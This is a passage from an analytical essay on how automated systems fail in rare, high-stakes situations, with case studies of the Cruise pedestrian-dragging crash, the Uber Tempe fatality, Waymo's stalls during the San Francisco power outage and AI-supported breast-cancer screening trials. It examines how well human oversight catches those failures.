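| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders the car to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
| 0.23 | braking | Its left front wheel runs over her |
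| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | up to 7.7 | It begins to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The software tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. It predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car kept accelerating as she crossed in front of it. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. After the Nissan hit her, the tracking became intermittent. The Cruise car braked only because its sensors detected an unidentified object in its path, and Cruise had programmed it to treat such objects as possible people. It braked too late to slow down by more than 0.5 mph.

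The software then had to determine which part of the car had struck her. It used tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. It wrongly placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its rule for a side impact like this one was to pull over, and it did so after standing still for a twentieth of a second.

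An error in the car's map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the car drove on to find somewhere else to stop. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because the software treated the resistance from the pedestrian's body and the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. The software never recognised that a person was under the car.

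### Why a safe default failed

A driverless car needs a safe fallback for when it cannot or should not keep driving. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition, which California defines as "a low-risk operating condition that an autonomous vehicle automatically resorts to" if its driving system fails or a human does not take over when asked. In practice this means a stable stop. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, because the engineering standard requires only a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if something else would be safer.

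Pulling over is a sensible default after most collisions, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind and holds up other traffic, including ambulances. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads or getting in the way at emergency scenes. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design, though neither report confirms it.

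To see when the default is wrong, let r be the probability that someone is lying under or against the car, H the harm of moving in that case, and c the harm of staying in the lane. Pulling over is the better choice only if

r × H < c

If dragging a person is a thousand times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should pull over only when the chance of dragging someone is below 1 in 1,000. The chance is far lower than that after a scraped bumper, but far higher after the car has hit something it presumes to be a person, whichever side took the impact. Cruise's rule depended on the point of impact, which the sensors were likely to get wrong when a person was very close to the car.

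The car could also have waited for help. Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona, who answered cars' questions without steering them. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, by which time the car had been moving for up to three seconds. According to Cruise's later notes, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the car's hood and heard the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw. Remote helpers can be overloaded or mistaken, but even a perfect one cannot help if the car acts before they can answer. Staying in the lane for another ten seconds would have had very little downside.

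Developers also get few chances to test fallback manoeuvres on the road. A car's collision response runs only after a collision, and Cruise described this one as causing its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Ordinary lane-keeping is tested on every mile. A safe default therefore tends to be least tested in the situations it is meant for, unless its developer simulates them.

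### Missing concepts and unused information

The software seems to have lacked two concepts it needed. One was a collision between other road users. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the paths predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but Exponent found that the software did not account for that possibility when planning the Cruise car's path. Koopman infers that it could not represent such a collision or its results. If so, the learning problem was not realizable, and more data from ordinary driving would not have helped.

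The software also lacked the concept of a person under the car. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified them as part of a person. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a shorter follow-up, suggests that the training data probably included no such images. If so, staged or simulated examples could have helped.

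The car also did not combine the signals it had. It had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, then lost track of her when she was a few feet away. It had hit something it presumed to be a person. Its anti-lock brakes had come on as a wheel went over her, and a wheel later spun as the car tried to move. Each signal could have had an innocent explanation, but together they left little doubt that she was under the car.

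Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver needs no previous experience of a person trapped under a car, only the understanding that someone who disappears from view must still be nearby. Koopman similarly proposes that driverless cars should not move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is clear. This simple rule covers many situations that nobody has foreseen, including very unusual ones like this.

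### How rarity and high stakes can share a cause

The argument about rare situations assumes that the stakes are higher in them, and the Cruise crash suggests one reason they might be. An accident under way puts somebody in danger, and it also puts people and vehicles in positions they almost never occupy in normal traffic. The danger and the unusual positions tend to occur together because the accident causes both. Koopman makes the related point that many rare risks with severe consequences probably arise when normal operation has already broken down.

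Accidents can also make errors more likely. The first impact disrupted the car's tracking of the pedestrian, and the second left her too close for its laser sensors to detect her properly. In other crashes, the impact may damage the sensors. A single accident can therefore make a scene rarer, raise its stakes and increase the system's error rate.

How far this generalises depends on how many accidents look unusual. In a hypothetical set of a million traffic scenes, ten have an accident under way and 1% of the normal scenes look unusual.

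| | If 9 of the 10 accidents look unusual | If 1 of the 10 does |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident in an unusual scene | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Chance of an accident in an ordinary-looking scene | 0.0001% | 0.0009% |
| Ratio between the two | about 890 | about 11 |
| Share of accidents in unusual scenes | 90% | 10% |

In both cases, an unusual scene is much more dangerous than an ordinary one, even though more than 99.9% of unusual scenes are harmless. The fact that most are harmless therefore doesn't count against the argument. But the cases differ in whether most of the danger is in unusual or ordinary scenes. If only one accident in ten looks unusual, a developer who concentrates on unusual scenes will miss 90% of accidents.

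NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal inquiry into Cruise, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between the company's cars and pedestrians. Only five involved a collision, and three an injury. Someone had already picked out these scenes as conflicts, so the share of harmless scenes among all odd ones is presumably even higher.

Many deadly situations are ordinary. Cruise cited more than 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, and few of those deaths can have involved anything as strange as this crash. Even this crash began in a familiar way, when a driver failed to brake for a person in a crosswalk. Smith objects to summing up the incident as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", partly because that leaves out the hit-and-run driver and the much larger toll of everyday driving.

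The common-cause argument therefore supports the claim that stakes are higher on average in rare situations, at least when an accident is what makes the situation rare. It does not show that most harm happens in rare situations, and for human drivers most harm probably happens in ordinary ones. Rare situations could account for a much larger share of the remaining harm for a driverless car that already handles ordinary traffic well.

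### Was the crash avoidable or foreseeable?

Cruise stressed that a human driver had caused the first impact. The police agreed that the Nissan's driver, who fled, was most at fault, and they also cited the pedestrian for crossing against the signal. But neither the driver nor the pedestrian had any part in the Cruise car's decision to move again after it had stopped. That decision is the clearest failure in the case, and Exponent's comparison with an attentive human applies directly to it.

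It is less clear whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculated that it would have stopped in time if it had started to brake at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. That is when she landed in its lane, so if the car had reacted only to her landing, it would have had to respond instantly. Koopman concludes that prompt braking could have avoided contact, but he accepts that some delay may be unavoidable. Braking slightly later would still have reduced the force of the impact.

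The argument that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian is stronger if it should have reacted when the Nissan hit her. At that moment, the Cruise car was about 75 feet from the point where it would later hit her, more than three times the distance it needed to stop. It could have taken two seconds to react and still have stopped in time. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the Cruise car's collision with her might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds.

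Exponent also estimated that human drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake, so a human would probably have hit her too. That is a fair defence against blame, but developers promote driverless cars partly on their fast reactions. Koopman criticises the report for comparing the car with a human at some points and with an immature machine at others.

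Cruise staff internally described the scenario as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman considers it "quite foreseeable" that a crash will throw a pedestrian into another lane. Slowing down beside a likely collision is useful wherever the person lands, so the car didn't need to predict the exact landing spot, which would be unreasonable to expect of software.

A related problem appeared at Zoox in May 2025, when an electric scooter hit one of its empty robotaxis in San Francisco and the rider fell beside it. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the car kept turning before it stopped, but did not touch the rider again. The rider had only minor injuries. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault that could let a stopped or very slow car move off after it had lost track of a person lying next to it. Cruise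 and Zoox had now both found that their cars might drive on with someone on the ground beside or beneath them.

### How much a rare fault can matter

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer kept the cars on the road, citing the fleet's overall safety record. That record was too short to support the decision. One serious injury in about five million miles is a rate of 0.2 per million miles, close to Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers, but with a single event the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere between 0.005 and 1.1.

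Cruise later reviewed past driving and simulations to estimate how rare the fault was. The review took three weeks, partly because the circumstances were so rare. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If every such collision caused a serious injury, the fault would add between 0.01 and 0.1 serious crashes per million miles. The upper figure is almost half the human benchmark for serious crashes of all kinds. Even the lower figure is about equal to Waymo's current rate for all serious crashes.

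Cruise's lower figure may be optimistic. If the fault caused such a collision once in 100 million miles, the chance of seeing one within the first five million would be about 5%. At one in 10 million miles, it would be 39%. This comparison is weak evidence, because Cruise looked for the fault after it had caused a crash.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Two days later the company paused its driverless fleet nationwide, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still after hitting the pedestrian. The update changed the system that detects collisions and chooses a response, so it addressed the dragging. The recall report describes no change to how the cars anticipate collisions between other road users.

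The department also objected to how Cruise had handled the aftermath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had probably tried to show the department the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out that the car dragged the woman. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, though it called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership.

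Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The pedestrian reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business, and by January 2025 NHTSA had closed its inquiry, partly because Cruise no longer had any driverless cars on public roads. NBC Miami links General Motors' exit to the collision, but the driving error was only partly responsible for Cruise's troubles. Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to be open about the dragging arguably did the company far more damage than the crash itself.

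## Human backup for driverless cars: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2025

Cruise's remote staff could not prevent the dragging because the car moved before they had time to answer. A developer can fix that by making the car wait, but people can fail to catch a system's rare errors for other reasons. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the operator responsible for taking over from a self-driving test car was looking down when the car killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's remote staff were at work, but a power cut caused the cars to send them more requests than they could answer.

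### Tempe: six seconds without a driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, was travelling at about 45 mph. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

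| Seconds before impact | What the software took the pedestrian for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
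| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

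The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried about false alarms causing the car to brake violently for nothing, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. During that second, the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over, though the car gave her no alert. If the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not prevent the crash after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

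Braking at Uber's limit of 0.71 g as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph, according to a rough estimate that assumes the brakes came on quickly. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had disabled Volvo's system during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

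With those safeguards gone, the operator was the main protection against a crash. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again one second before. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing mid-block, and their training covered such encounters. But operators seldom met an emergency that the car would not handle. Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode.

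### Why attention fades

People are bad at monitoring reliable machines. The NTSB cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring showing that operators grow complacent, and notes that they are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. Laboratory experiments on how people miss rare targets support this conclusion.

This means that better software can make its supervisor worse at catching errors. In a hypothetical example, a car needs its operator to intervene once every 100 miles and the operator misses 5% of those occasions, so an error gets through every 2,000 miles on average. The developer then improves the software tenfold, so the car needs intervention only once every 1,000 miles, but the operator relaxes and misses 35%. An error now gets through about every 2,900 miles, which makes the supervised car only 1.4 times as safe.

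The operator in Tempe looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. If errors had come at random moments, she would have been looking at the road for about two-thirds of them, far fewer than the 99 in 100 that oversight had to stop in the worked example of rare and routine decisions. The comparison is crude, since a driver can recover from a short glance, but some of her glances were long, including one of 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road during her first loop that evening.

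Tempe is an imperfect example of attention fading during a drive, though, because the operator's show was already streaming when the car left for public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also called her distraction a typical effect of complacency, which could have built up over months of uneventful driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy, even though managers seldom checked video from the cameras facing the operators.

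Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator, about five months before the crash. A new tablet had made recording easier, and the change let Uber run more cars. But the second person could also watch the road and, as the NTSB pointed out, remind the first of her responsibilities. If two people each looked away about a third of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. That is still far from 1%, but having a colleague in the next seat would probably also deter most people from streaming a television show.

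Companies can reduce operators' inattention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds and notifies a supervisor. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay, so that less depended on the operator.

### San Francisco: every car asks at once

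Waymo's taxis have no operator on board, and its remote staff do not watch the cars continuously. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) explains that the staff answer specific questions from the cars, and that the software can use or reject their advice. An agent therefore doesn't have to notice a problem in hours of uneventful driving. But a car can send a question only about a difficulty its software has recognised. Uber's software in Tempe recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to answer a question about it.

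On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They sometimes also ask remote assistance to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages.

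Human backup also worked at first in the San Francisco outage. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that traffic signals began to fail by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for human help rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

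Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages. The commission counts a stoppage when a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. That is about two stoppages per car and at least 53 hours of standing still in total. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stoppages, not cars. Waymo cautions that some stoppages had other causes, such as heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour.

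In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at a time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Of these agents, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). One agent for 43 cars may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

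### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple queue model shows how quickly the 70 agents can fall behind. All the numbers except the 70 are invented. If each agent answers two requests a minute, together they can answer 140. Normal demand is 100 a minute, so they have capacity to spare. In the outage, demand rises to 317 a minute and the backlog grows by 177 requests a minute.

After about a minute and a half, 280 requests are waiting, and every new one will wait at least two minutes for an agent. After four minutes, the backlog is 708 and the wait is five minutes. If demand then returns to normal, the agents can reduce the backlog by only 40 requests a minute, so they need another 18 minutes to clear it. If demand stayed high, the backlog would eventually stop growing because waiting cars don't send new requests, but by then most of the cars in the area would be stopped.

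The staffing looks generous if cars need help independently. With an average of 100 independent requests a minute, demand would exceed 140 in about one minute in 16,000, or roughly once every 11 days, and then by very little. A minute with 317 requests would effectively never occur. But requests are not independent during a power cut, because hundreds of cars face the same problem at once.

An annual average would hide the failure almost completely. An hour at 317 requests a minute produces about 19,000 requests, compared with more than 52 million in a normal year. If the agents answered every request in that hour late and all the others on time, they would still have answered 99.96% of the year's requests on time. Average response times are therefore a poor guide to oversight in an emergency, just as average loss is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in a rare situation.

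More staff would help, but matching the peak in this example would take 159 agents, and more than half of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. The order in which agents answer also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are stuck behind one another, answering the last nine first frees none of them. He suspected that poor handling of the queue could cause much longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Koopman similarly blamed the company's operations more than its driving software, calling the event an "operational management failure" (quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*).

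### What the stoppages cost

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage had happened at one, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no two-minute stop. In over 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself, but staff or first responders had to retrieve about 60 cars manually. The main harm was congestion, in a city where failed signals had already caused gridlock.

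Much of the difference from Tempe comes from what the cars did by default when no human responded. Uber's car kept going, while Waymo's cars stood still. Waiting is much safer for a single car at a dark intersection, but it causes more disruption as more cars do it, and the disruption was worst where they got in the way of emergency crews.

The power cut also created more emergencies, as people got stuck in elevators and building alarms went off. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than its daily average. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of the emergency services as well, describes three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way:

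- At about 2:20 pm, firefighters who had reached the burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 pm they were still asking when help would come.
- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire soon after 5:30 pm. At 5:53 pm a dispatcher was still on hold with the hotline, 21 minutes after the city had first told the company to keep its cars out of the area.

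The first case happened well before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain it. In the other two, the shortage of help affected the people trying to report the problem as well as the cars. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a Waymo manager admitting that "we did not perform well in that regard".

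The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes many more went unrecorded because its staff were busy, but accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The large majority of the day's emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

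These records do not show that the delays caused any deaths, although a 40-minute delay to an ambulance easily could. The risk would be greater in a larger disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire. As in the Cruise crash, the same event can both raise the stakes and cause errors, and the people who would have corrected them may be unavailable in a citywide disaster.

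An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

### A fix that asks people less

Waymo changed its procedure after the outage. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to check with staff before crossing. Wang (2026) reports these changes from a city hearing in March, in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. At the hearing, Waymo accepted responsibility for the communication failures and said it was giving its hotline staff more training and setting up a way to deal with the most urgent problems first.

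In the invented queue, the outage adds 217 requests a minute, and the agents can handle only 40 of them. The cars would have to send about 82% fewer extra requests for the agents to keep up. Cutting the number of requests is therefore a sensible remedy, and probably a better one than doubling the staff. But it removes the human check from the situation Waymo had introduced it for, so safety there depends more on the software.

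The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can manage. If none of them went wrong, the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,300 with 95% confidence. But people approved an unknown number of those crossings, so they don't test the software alone. During the outage, police also had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections, a kind of situation that led to one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026.

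Other events have since affected many cars at once. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, several got stuck on flooded streets there and caused traffic jams before the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, Waymo stopped all its San Francisco cars before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Stopping early avoids both the errors and the surge in requests, but it works only for events that someone can forecast, such as storms, and the power cut came without notice.

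### When the helper is wrong

Remote help can also fail when an agent is available and answers. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody in it approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", although the NTSB found that the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus.

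The software had correctly stopped the car, and the human's answer then led it to break the law. Other cases from the school-bus recall began with a software fault, but here the human check caused the error. Waymo says that its cars can reject bad advice. That protects against an instruction to drive into something the sensors can detect. It offers little protection when the software requests help with a question it cannot resolve, because the car has no independent way to detect a wrong answer.

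*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses this case to cast doubt on the companies' assurances, and raises the possibility that the agent had no American driving licence or that a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely. The exemption from holding an American licence applies to Waymo's overseas agents, and this agent was in Michigan. The usual one-way delay to Waymo's American centres is about 0.15 seconds, which should not matter much when the car and the bus are both stopped. Human error is at least as plausible, but the NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

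Investigators can't estimate the agents' error rate from one wrong answer. They would need to know how many such questions the agents answered and how many they got right.

### What the companies would not disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles how often their remote staff intervene: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to say. In replies published by Markey's office, May Mobility treated such details as confidential business information, and Nuro argued that they could compromise security or reveal proprietary information.

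Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but because these figures are shares of all remote interactions, they don't show whether the number of interactions per mile rose or fell.

The inquiry also found that about half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, which is true of no other company in the group. Average one-way delays ranged from 0.1 to at least 0.3 seconds. Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. No federal standards govern any of this. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance.

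Waymo's public figures give only a loose upper limit on how much human help each ride gets. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars give about 400,000 rides in that time, so the agents can spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each ride. If an answer takes half a minute, as in the invented queue, they could be answering anything from almost no requests to three or four per ride.

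If requests for help are rare, the staff may have plenty of spare capacity but little practice with the cases that matter. If requests are common, even a modest surge could overwhelm the staff, and the cars' good safety record would depend more on human help than is visible in their crash statistics.

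## Breast-cancer screening: rare cases that are mostly caught

Conditions for human oversight are much better in breast screening than in driverless cars, where human backup had to work within seconds or answer hundreds of cars at once. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, doesn't change while a radiologist looks at it, and in many countries two radiologists read every one. Cancer is rare among the women screened, at three or four cases per 1,000 in North America according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and missing a case can be fatal. If human oversight can make AI safe in rare, high-stakes cases, it should do so here, and the best trial so far suggests that it mostly does.

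### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as usual. In the other group, a commercial AI program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

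Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
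| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, from two readings per examination to about 1.1, so roughly one examination in nine must have had a second reader.

Of every 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, about eight had cancer. Screening missed 1.55 of them and raised about 15 false alarms, so it was right for 98.4% of the women. A program that called every mammogram clear would have been right for 99.2% but found no cancers, so average accuracy is a poor measure here.

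### Cancers that surface between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and they are the best available count of what screening missed. There were 82 in the AI-supported group and 93 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described this as fewer missed cancers, but the difference could easily be chance. The ratio of the AI-supported group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%.

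The interval cancers in the AI-supported group also looked less dangerous. That group had 43 of the faster-growing subtypes, compared with 59 in the control group. If AI support made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur in about one trial in nine.

The statistical evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger, but the rise is harder to interpret. Judging by the published rates, radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer cancers were found afterwards in their group. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably otherwise have been found at a later screening, after the follow-up ended, or never. Finding a cancer early usually helps, but finding one that would never have caused trouble leads to needless treatment, and both raise the measured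 sensitivity. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. No trial has yet shown that AI support reduces deaths.

Even a better reader could not have caught all of the missed cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases, the radiologists could see nothing wrong even in hindsight. If the same share holds for MASAI, only about 26 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group were visible at screening, and AI-supported screening found about 93% of all visible cancers.

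Finding cancers that don't show on a mammogram requires a different test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial in which AI identified women at high risk despite a clear mammogram. Those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure".

### Germany: the AI checks the radiologists

The largest study published so far is PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that radiologists using AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal. The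 researchers corrected for this statistically, but the result is less secure than a randomised trial's. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

PRAIM is especially useful because it recorded both when the AI corrected radiologists and when radiologists corrected the AI. The software tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had what Vara calls a safety net. The radiologist first read the images without help, and an alert appeared only if the radiologist judged them clear. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

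So the AI caught about ten times as many of the radiologists' misses as they caught of its misses. Most of the measured benefit came from the AI checking the radiologists, although the arrangement is usually described as human oversight of AI. Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. Those figures make a strong economic case for dropping the human check on most images, but doing so would have meant missing 20 women's diagnoses among roughly 155,000 examinations.

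More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were early and confined to the milk ducts, and some of them would never become dangerous. The paper appeared before PRAIM had data on interval cancers, which would help show how useful the extra detection was.

Other programmes have had smaller gains than MASAI, or none. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that AI in Denmark raised detection by one cancer per 1,000 women and cut recalls by a fifth. In a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million examinations and found that detection with AI was almost equal to that of two radiologists, with a ratio of 1.01. MASAI's 29% gain is towards the top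 of the range, though even equal detection with much less work is a success.

### Rare is different from novel

Cancer is rare in screening but not novel, and developers can collect examples from many years and countries. At MASAI's rates, a programme that screens a million women a year finds about 6,000 cancers. Vara trained and tested its models on more than two million images, and radiologists outlined findings on more than 200,000 of them. Developers can also make the share of cancers in the training data as high as they like, however low it is in the clinic.

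All four combinations of frequency in use and coverage in training occur.

| | Many training examples | Few or none |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in use | A cancer on a standard mammogram | A person trapped under a car |
| Common in use | A normal mammogram | Every image, after a clinic switches to an unfamiliar scanner |

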